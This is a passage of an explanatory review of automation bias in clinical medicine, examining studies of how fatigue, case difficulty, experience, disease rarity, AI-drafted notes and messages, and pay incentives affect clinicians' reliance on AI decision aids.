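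The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, the safe choice, and to fall back more often on their usual rating for that type of call. Neither effect was large. In the overlapping shifts, the tired nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses (95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval about zero to 0.10). Before breaks, both differences went slightly the other way.

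Andersson and colleagues report that the data favoured "no effect" over decision fatigue by more than 22 to 1 in all four tests. Those ratios overstate the evidence, because their model of decision fatigue allowed for effects of 10 points or more on an urgency scale that runs only from 0 to 4. Against a prediction that broad, almost any small effect counts as evidence for "no effect".

The researchers designed their study to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the model is rescaled to expect effects of about that size, a rough recalculation for urgency in the overlapping shifts gives a ratio close to 1, which is little evidence either way. The intervals are more informative than the ratios. They allow for a small effect but exclude one as large as in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, where the share of orthopaedic patients scheduled for surgery fell from about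 40% to 20% during a half-day shift.

The same records also show that time of day can be a misleading measure of decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight, but the difference nearly disappeared when tired and fresh nurses took similar calls at the same time. The prescribing studies might have the same weakness, although data from one Swedish telephone service cannot show that they are wrong.

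The nurses used a decision-support system during calls, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. The study therefore did not test automation bias, though it weakens one argument for expecting more of it late in a shift.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Researchers can use colonoscopy to test whether AI protects tired clinicians. The doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark possible growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

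The evidence is mixed on whether doctors find fewer adenomas later in the day. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which the adenoma detection rate fell from 26.1% in the morning to 21.0% in the afternoon among doctors who worked all day. But *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* describes a study of more than 100,000 screening examinations in which afternoon procedures were 1.14 times as likely to detect advanced growths.

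Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients, comparing the earlier and later hours of each morning and afternoon session. One AI system marked growths. Another warned doctors when they withdrew the camera too fast or might have missed part of the bowel, but did not mark growths. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), a study in Montreal, compared a doctor's first three examinations of the day with later ones.

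| Study and type of help | Adenoma detection rate, earlier → later |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, no AI | 13.7% → 5.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, growths marked | 25.3% → 14.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, speed and coverage warnings | 19.5% → 20.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, both systems | 27.8% → 35.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, no AI | 39.4% → 40.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, growths marked | 49.9% → 39.9% |

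In the study by Lu and colleagues, doctors' detection rate fell by 10.6 percentage points when they had only the AI system that marks growths, compared with 8.0 points without AI. The 10.6-point fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the group had only 268 patients. Detection held up in the two groups that received warnings about speed and coverage. Tired doctors may have benefited more from reminders to search properly than from help recognising what was on the screen. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline because the rate for all the AI groups together barely changed (23.0% to 22.1%), but the separate group results do not support that conclusion for the marking system alone.

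In Montreal, AI raised the detection rate by about 10 points early in the day but did not raise it later. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors grew tired of the alerts and responded to them less. From early to late in the day, the rate fell by 10.0 points with AI and rose by 1.5 points without it. The difference between these changes is 11.5 points, but its rough 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 24 points in the same direction to 1 point in the other. Patients were not randomly assigned to early or late examinations in either city.

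Another trial suggests that AI may protect against the effects of fatigue. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, AI that marked growths raised the adenoma detection rate by 11.0 percentage points before noon and 15.6 points after, though chance could explain the 4.6-point difference. Overall, AI often helps doctors find more adenomas at any time of day, but it is unclear whether it helps more when they are tired.

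None of these studies included deliberately wrong AI advice or compared how doctors responded to the AI's mistakes early and late in the day, so they cannot show whether fatigue increases automation bias. The fall in Montreal could have happened because doctors ignored correct alerts, the opposite of automation bias. Alternatively, they could have searched less carefully and trusted the AI to mark anything important, which would lead to omission errors.

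Recordings of the examinations could help separate these explanations. Researchers could identify growths that appeared on screen without an alert and compare how often doctors noticed them early and late in the day. They would also need recordings made without AI, on which they could later run the same system to find the growths it would have missed. If doctors with AI overlooked more of the growths the system missed or would have missed late in the day than early, and doctors without AI did not, that would be evidence that fatigue amplifies omission errors.

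## Case difficulty and clinical experience

A case can be difficult because the clinician is unsure of the answer or because the decision aid's advice is hard to check. A GP who can't remember whether two drugs interact is unsure, but can look it up in half a minute. A pathologist may be confident that a sample contains about 30% tumour cells and still have no quick way to check an AI estimate of 45%, because that would mean counting thousands of cells. Clinical experience helps with both problems, but experienced clinicians also start with more correct answers, which wrong advice can lead them to change.

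### Unsure of the answer, or unable to check the advice

Lyell and Coiera use the term "verification complexity" for how hard it is to check an aid's output. They kept 40 of the 890 papers they found and rated the verification complexity of each task. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, although researchers outside medicine had mostly believed it occurs only when people do several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and advice that was hard to verify. Someone monitoring a machine can often check it by reading one gauge, but a clinician checking a diagnosis has to gather several findings, keep them in mind and judge whether they fit together.

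Multitasking and hard checks may therefore both increase automation bias by using up attention and working memory. The evidence is indirect, because only 6 of the 40 studies were in health care, and studies of different tasks also differ in their participants, aids and error rates. Wrong alerts did no more harm in Lyell and colleagues' complex prescribing scenarios than in their simpler ones, but the complex scenarios differed mainly in giving students more medicines to check.

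The two kinds of difficulty call for different remedies. A clinician who is unsure needs more knowledge or a second opinion, because quicker access to the evidence won't help much if they can't interpret it. If they could interpret the evidence but have no time to find it, they need a better display, such as a dose warning that shows the patient's latest kidney results. In the cost-benefit rule described earlier, uncertainty lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches a mistake, while verification complexity mainly raises *t*, the time the check takes. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load, which would help clinicians who struggle to check advice more than those who lack the knowledge to judge it.

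### Switching towards right and wrong advice

In Goddard's prescribing experiment, case difficulty, GPs' confidence in their decisions and their trust in the specific aid used were related to how often they changed their prescriptions. Their age, general trust in decision aids and experience of using them were not significantly related to this. GPs with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often but did not have a higher rate of negative consultations, although there were too few negative consultations for a reliable comparison.

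When the GPs switched prescriptions after seeing the advice, they corrected about 68 mistakes and gave up 27 correct answers, which raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. The aid's advice was right in 364 cases (70%) and wrong in 156. If the GPs' first answers were right about half the time in both groups, they accepted about 38% of the corrections they needed and gave up about 34% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. They seem to have barely distinguished good advice from bad, and most of the benefit came from the aid usually being right.

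A larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. In it, 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students viewed 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with made-up AI probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three photographs. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct advice and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice.

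When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer 51% of the time (784 of 1,530 answers). When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 54% of the time (174 of 322). The advice did not cause all of those 174 switches, since participants also abandoned 9% of their correct answers when the AI gave the same answer.

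The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder. Participants rated their confidence in their unaided answers at 3.2 out of 6 for those photographs and 4.0 for the others. Giving advice more weight when unsure is reasonable, but this works badly if the aid also tends to fail on hard cases.

People may defer to other people in the same way they defer to AI. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, identical wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert. In a breast screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Final decisions were still less accurate overall when AI was the first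 reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women.

### Years of experience

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, is the best-known evidence on experience. Radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists got only 25% of ratings right, little better than inexperienced ones (20%) and much worse than very experienced ones (46%). The very experienced group had worked as radiologists for at least 15 years, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

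These figures do not show how much harm wrong advice does in an ordinary clinic. Besides the baseline problem described earlier, the researchers made up the suggestions themselves, and the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Radiologists might take more care with real patients. But they might also be worse at catching a better system's mistakes, because a system that is rarely wrong should make them less suspicious. A BI-RADS suggestion is also hard to verify, because the reader has to judge the whole image again and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

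False AI findings did not seem to sway the most experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

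This study compared reading with false AI marks to reading without AI, so it is a cleaner test of harm than the study by Dratsch and colleagues. But each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups could reflect the individual readers more than their experience. Experts can also check this kind of mark quickly. For example, one false mark was on a normal widening where an artery branches, which an experienced reader might recognise.

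Hedman and colleagues also conclude that wrong AI suggestions did not mislead their most experienced doctors, but their figures contradict this. Among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%.

The conclusion seems to rest on an index of automation bias that divides the number of correct answers people gave up by the number they kept. Hedman and colleagues treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI was misleading people. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, which still means they gave up about 47% of their correct answers. The last column of the table converts each group's index to this percentage.

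| Clinical experience | Accuracy, unaided → wrong advice | Points lost | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% → 17% | 18 | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% → 24% | 16 | about 55% |
| 6–10 years | 42% → 27% | 15 | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% → 36% | 20 | about 47% |

The most experienced doctors were the most likely to keep a correct answer after wrong advice, but their accuracy fell by the most percentage points because they had more correct answers to lose. A hospital that counts harmed patients would therefore see little benefit from their greater resistance to wrong advice, although they still made the fewest errors overall. The comparison uses only three photographs, so one unusual image could greatly change any of these figures.

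### Skilled readers and hard cancers

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) measured skill directly in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They reanalysed a British study of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty readers each read the same 180 women's mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without the software. The original researchers found no significant difference on average.

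Povyakalo and colleagues defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software. Their measure of a reader's skill was

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly did not recall for more tests. A reader who catches 80% of cancers and clears 75% of healthy women scores 0.55. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

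The researchers then modelled how the chance of catching a cancer depended on the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty, with and without the software. The software raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the 6 most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). On average, each less skilled reader caught less than one extra cancer, while each of the most skilled readers missed about two more.

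The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without the software, the most skilled readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and the others caught 29%. With it, the most skilled readers caught about 26%, losing their whole advantage on those cases. Software that fails on the same cancers as people is also a poor backup, because it adds least on the cases where readers most need help.

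This finding justifies further tests but is not firm evidence. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the software seemed to help or harm. The most skilled readers may also have been partly lucky in the unaided session, in which case they would have done worse in any other session. The researchers doubt this explanation because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). They also found no significant effect among cancers the software had failed to mark. However, in two further studies with many such cancers, radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it.

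### A mark is easier to check than silence

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the eye-tracking study of mammography that AuntMinnie reported, also involved experienced readers. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked. The AI was right in the other 32 cases, marking 26 cancers and clearing 6 healthy women.

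With AI, median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader caught 5 or 6 of the 14 instead of 10. But readers did better with AI when it wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%.

One explanation is that a false mark is much easier to check than a missing one, because the reader only has to look at one spot instead of searching the whole image again. In the aneurysm study, experienced readers also resisted false marks. Experience may therefore protect clinicians better against commission errors than omission errors, at least when the aid points to a specific place.

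Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, treats the improvement on false marks as evidence of well-judged scepticism, but the readers may instead have followed the suspicion score, from 10 to 100, that the system gave each marked area. In an example from AuntMinnie, a healthy woman's mammogram had marks with scores of 35 and 10, and the number of readers who marked an area for recall fell from six to two when they could see the marks and scores. If the readers were following the low scores rather than rejecting the marks, they were trusting the AI, and it happened to help.

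Readers also recalled fewer women in both groups of cases where the AI was wrong, so some of the change may come from a general reluctance to recall in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, and no control group read the cases twice without it, so it is unclear how much of the fall in sensitivity came from the AI.

Eye movements changed much less than sensitivity did. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on those cancers, but the researchers' abstract and their comments in Hall's article link the shorter fixations to the false marks. Given how little their search changed, many readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

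Hall (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists looked longer at areas with lesions when they had AI, and their reading time, sensitivity and specificity did not change. AI may therefore redirect attention more than it reduces it, which helps when the AI's marks are in the right places.

### When disease is rare

Like the head-scan system in the earlier example, a screening aid is almost always right when it raises no alarm, and the rarer the disease, the more often it is right. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides realistic numbers for an example. It reports a test of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer at screening or during follow-up, and cleared 94.3% of the others.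 It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, which implies that about 17.2 per 1,000 had cancer.

The table applies those rates to 10,000 women in screening and to 10,000 women in an imagined clinic where 20% have cancer. The AI's accuracy would differ in a real clinic, partly because tumours that cause symptoms are often larger.

| | Screening | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 172 | 2,000 |
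| Women the AI does not flag | 9,347 | 8,462 |
| Unflagged women with cancer | 79 (1 in 118) | 918 (1 in 9) |
| Flagged women with cancer | 93 of 653 (14%) | 1,082 of 1,538 (70%) |

With the same AI, a doctor in the clinic would therefore soon learn that unflagged patients often have cancer, while a screening reader would learn that they hardly ever do.

Many of the 79 cancers would not have been visible at screening, since some appeared up to three years later. If a careful reader could see 30 of them, that would be about 1 in every 312 unflagged women. A reader who assesses 100 women a day would then have no such cancer among the unflagged women on about three days in four.

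At one minute each, fully searching the 9,347 unflagged mammograms would take about 156 hours, or roughly 5 hours for each of the 30 visible cancers. Many people would think 5 hours worthwhile to catch a cancer early, but a hurried reader can easily feel that the next search is not worth a minute, because 311 of every 312 searches find nothing.

If the absence of an AI mark lowered readers' sensitivity as much as in the eye-tracking study, they would catch about 12 of the 30 visible cancers instead of 21, missing 9 or 10 more per 10,000 women. The AI's correct marks might make up for this by drawing attention to cancers readers would otherwise have overlooked, so a screening programme needs to count both effects.

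The effect in practice could be smaller or larger than in the experiment. Of the 20 women in Taib and colleagues' test set whom the AI had classed as healthy, 14 had cancer, compared with 1 in 118 in the screening example. The readers in the experiment therefore had far more reason to doubt a negative result from the AI, although they may not have known it. According to Hall, they also had limited experience with AI, so they had not spent years learning to trust it. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when a software update changes its performance.

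Even without an aid, readers are more likely to miss a rare disease, because people tend to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. A study of automation bias at low prevalence therefore needs a comparison group of unaided readers who see cancer equally rarely. Comparing a test set full of cancers with everyday screening would mix automation bias with the effect of low prevalence.

### Difficulty combined with pressure

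The effects of time pressure and fatigue may depend on what makes a case difficult. On the cost-benefit account, time pressure should do the most harm when advice is slow to check. Fatigue may do more harm when the clinician has the evidence but struggles to interpret it. Experience might help in both situations, since an expert needs less time and effort to recognise a harmless mark. But even an expert has to search the whole image to find a cancer that the aid missed.

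No experiment covered here tests these predictions in clinicians. Lyell and colleagues varied complexity and interruptions, but interrupted students only in the simple scenarios, so they could not test whether interruptions do more harm in complex ones. Hedman and colleagues gave everyone the same 30 seconds per photograph. Outside medicine, Tunstall and Rice combined time pressure with the difficulty of finding a target, but their aid was highly reliable, so their results mostly concern the benefits of following good advice.

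The gap may exist because such a study would need a very large sample. It would have to compare amplification in easy and hard cases, which requires eight conditions instead of four. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two amplifications would take about 5,200 independent decisions in each condition, or around 42,000 in total, which is four times the total in the earlier example of a 5-point amplification.

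Researchers could make the study more manageable by having the same clinicians work in every condition and by choosing advice that differs sharply in how long it takes to check. They would also need to match the cases on how often unaided clinicians get them wrong. Otherwise, the advice that is slow to check might come with the hardest cases, and researchers could not separate the effect of checking time from the effect of case difficulty.

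## Approving notes, messages and reports drafted by AI

A clinician who approves an AI-drafted note, message or report has to check a whole text rather than a single mark or score. Some errors are false statements that read as smoothly as the true ones, and others are omissions that nothing on the page reveals. To find either kind, the clinician has to compare the draft with the patient's record, the images or their own memory of the consultation, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

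A doctor writing a reply about a blood test has to look up the result to quote it. If an AI draft already quotes a result, the doctor can send it without checking. The doctor also sees the draft before forming a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment.

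### Fifteen minutes or ninety

Suppose a GP approves 60 drafts a day and 3% of them, about two a day, contain a serious error. A full check against the record takes 90 seconds and catches 80% of the errors. A skim takes 15 seconds and catches 30%. Writing each text from scratch would take two minutes.

| | Skim | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per day | 15 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time saved compared with writing | 105 minutes | 30 minutes |
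| Serious errors caught per day | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Serious errors sent per day | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The full check uses 75 of the 105 minutes saved and stops 0.9 more errors a day, or one for every 83 minutes of extra work. On the cost-benefit account, the extra work is worthwhile if the typical error is a wrong dose, but a GP with a full waiting room will find it hard to sustain the checking.

A GP who skims would also overestimate how reliable the drafts are, because their error rate would seem to be 0.9% instead of 3%.

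### Wrong replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 US primary care physicians handled 18 simulated messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, they failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

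According to Epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the drafts containing errors without any edits. They missed the errors in about two-thirds of all drafts that contained them, so they must have edited and sent roughly another quarter without correcting the error. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of whether physicians checked a draft.

At the same miss rate, 1.2 of the 1.8 serious errors in the GP's day would reach patients. The true number could be higher, because people tend to miss rare problems more often, and errors are much rarer in the example than in the simulation (22% of drafts). It could also be lower, because physicians might read more carefully when a real patient will receive the reply. The study had no group writing replies without drafts, so it cannot show how many errors the physicians would have made by themselves. Every physician also received the same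 18 messages, so any effect of a longer inbox is a guess.

In ordinary practice, clinicians discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they were offered. Low use limits the harm from wrong drafts, but clinicians may not carefully check the drafts they use. They may pick the ones that look right, including those with fluent but false statements.

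The time savings are small and inconsistent. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and warns that reviewing the drafts may cancel it out. Over 60 messages, the saving is 20 minutes, much less than the extra 75 minutes needed for full checks in the example. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Some of the extra reading may have been checking, but a draft also gives a physician more to read. The New York system drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

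### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how physicians respond to wrong diagnostic advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases and 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the errors as subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to spot them.

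Blinded reviewers scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

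These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unmodified advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice would be larger. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the 28 points may overstate the harm.

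*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial also had no untrained group, so it shows only that the course did not prevent the errors, and the course may still have been of some use. The review suggests that such advice is hard to resist because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

Both groups of physicians had the same time limit, an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is far longer than clinicians typically spend on a drafted message. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time pressure, pay and fatigue as factors that worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary any of them.

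### Errors in drafted notes

Ambient AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings of clinicians with actor patients or came from public research collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, then tried to refute each one in two further reviews. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The scribes had no access to a patient record, which could have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

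Some of these errors would be easy to catch. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, which a doctor who remembers being on the phone would notice. Other errors are much harder to catch. One note gave a paracetamol dose of 500 mg up to four times a day, half of what the clinician had said. Another recorded an aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording. Both statements are plausible, and a doctor could correct them only by remembering the conversation or listening to it again.

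A heavy workload may do harm partly by delaying review until doctors have forgotten details of the visit. A doctor who reviews each draft as the patient leaves can check it against a fresh memory, but one who falls behind and reviews 20 drafts in the evening may not remember which patient mentioned an allergy. Fox and colleagues did not test this, because no clinician signed the notes in their study.

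The reported error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the study by Fox and colleagues, AI reviewers upheld 9.3% of the possible errors they rechecked under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians examined samples without knowing the AI's verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the AI reviewers had upheld, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones to be genuine. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. Fox and colleagues say they cannot tell which, and the second possibility would itself resemble automation bias.

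Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. On those figures, notes with invented content would still be about two-thirds as common without AI. Another vendor's study found errors in 24.4% of AI notes when it used an automated reviewer, but in only 6.2% when clinicians judged the notes unaided. The automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms, or the clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the errors.

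### What clinicians change

Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, often heavily. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions at a Californian health system. Editing reduced everyday medical terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, which suggests that clinicians mostly shortened the drafts. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, only four left the terminology unchanged in every section. Those four may still have corrected a number or a name, because the study counted only medical terms.

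Many of the edits clinicians make to AI drafts concern facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from the same health system. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medications. However, the researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited and did not compare them with recordings, so the results show what clinicians corrected or added but not what they missed.

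*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians about why they edit drafts. One draft had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Others left out symptoms that the patient had denied, or turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Clinicians seem to notice this last error fairly often, since their edits added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them (*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, 2026). But 26 of the 30 interviewees described editing for style and brevity and 25 for billing and legal reasons, compared with 17 for factual accuracy. A clinician who has only a minute for a draft may therefore spend it shortening the text instead of checking the facts.

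*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI note and deleted nothing from at least half of the 248 notes. The drafts may have been accurate but too brief, or the doctors may have filled obvious gaps and left false statements in place. The researchers estimated that reading all the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, not counting any time spent checking them against what the patient had said.

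Editing a draft does not necessarily improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and patient messages from simulated consultations, some written by an AI system and some by human clinicians. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit the notes in 40% of instances. Independent evaluators compared the versions before and after editing and found no significant improvement in the quality of care.

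### Where the saved time comes from

The largest field estimate of time saved by scribes comes from Rotenstein and colleagues, whose study of 8,581 US clinicians appears in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than expected without one. For a clinician who sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is 48 seconds per patient. This figure already accounts for the time clinicians spent checking notes, but nobody measured how thoroughly they checked. If they were skimming, switching to full checks like those in the example would add 75 seconds per note and make them slower than they were without a scribe.

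Developers report much larger time savings for drafted radiology reports. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to read and report an abnormal chest X-ray alone and 2.5 minutes with an AI draft. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average reported time for a CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. Neither paper separates time spent writing from time spent looking at the images. If writing took 10 of the original 26 minutes for a CT scan, at least 3 of the 13 minutes saved must have come from looking. Less looking may be harmless when the draft is right, but it could lead to omission errors when the draft leaves out a tumour. The developers of the CT system did not measure diagnostic accuracy, which they say needs a separate evaluation.

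Some AI drafts are nearly as good as a radiologist's own report. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that something was missing in 18.5% of evaluations for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. A radiologist who signed such drafts without checking them would do little more harm on average than by working alone, but would lose the benefit of a second reading. If the AI and the radiologist each independently missed something in 18% of cases, both would miss something in about 3%. In practice, people and AI tend to miss the same difficult findings, so the benefit of a careful check would be smaller.

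### Busy days and months of use

It is still unknown whether clinicians edit less on busy days or as they get used to a tool. None of the studies described here compared the same clinicians' editing on busy and quiet days or followed it from month to month. Cho and colleagues analysed notes from 17 months of use, but compared types of note section, clinicians and specialties, not dates or workloads.

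A fall in editing would also be hard to interpret, because the scribe may have improved or clinicians may have learned to say their findings aloud so that the software records them. In the New York study of patient messages, changes to the AI's instructions raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%, with no sign that clinicians had become complacent. A rise in editing would be just as hard to interpret, since physicians in Biro and colleagues' study often edited a wrong draft without correcting the error.

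A better measure would be the share of a draft's errors that remain in the signed version. Where recordings of the consultations still exist, researchers could compare this share on each clinician's busy and quiet days, since health systems already keep drafts, final notes and appointment times. To measure amplification, they would also need notes the same clinicians wrote without AI on both kinds of day.

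## Pay, productivity targets and liability

A GP who spends 90 seconds instead of 15 checking an AI draft may lose income, miss a productivity target or go home later, depending on how the employer pays. Malpractice law may also discourage clinicians from overruling a decision aid, because they may be easier to blame if the aid turns out to be right. No published experiment seems to have varied clinicians' pay and measured how much they relied on a decision aid. The closest evidence comes from studies of pay that did not involve decision aids, laboratory experiments with non-clinicians, mock trials, and reporting on health insurers.

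### The price of a minute

Suppose a radiologist earns $10 per scan and reads one every four minutes. If checking the AI's output adds one minute to each of 100 scans, the radiologist loses 100 minutes, enough to read 25 more scans and earn $250. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans and a check catches 80% of its mistakes, the checks prevent 1.6 errors, at a cost of about $156 each. That is a low price for a patient whose cancer would otherwise be missed, but it comes out of the radiologist's income.

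A salaried radiologist would lose no money by checking but would still need to find the time, either by working 100 minutes longer or by leaving 20 scans for someone else.

Many US employers measure output in relative value units (RVUs), which give a long or difficult service more credit than a short one. *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems* (Reid, Tom and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 physician organisations. On average, volume-based pay made up more than two-thirds of primary care doctors' compensation and almost three-quarters of specialists'.

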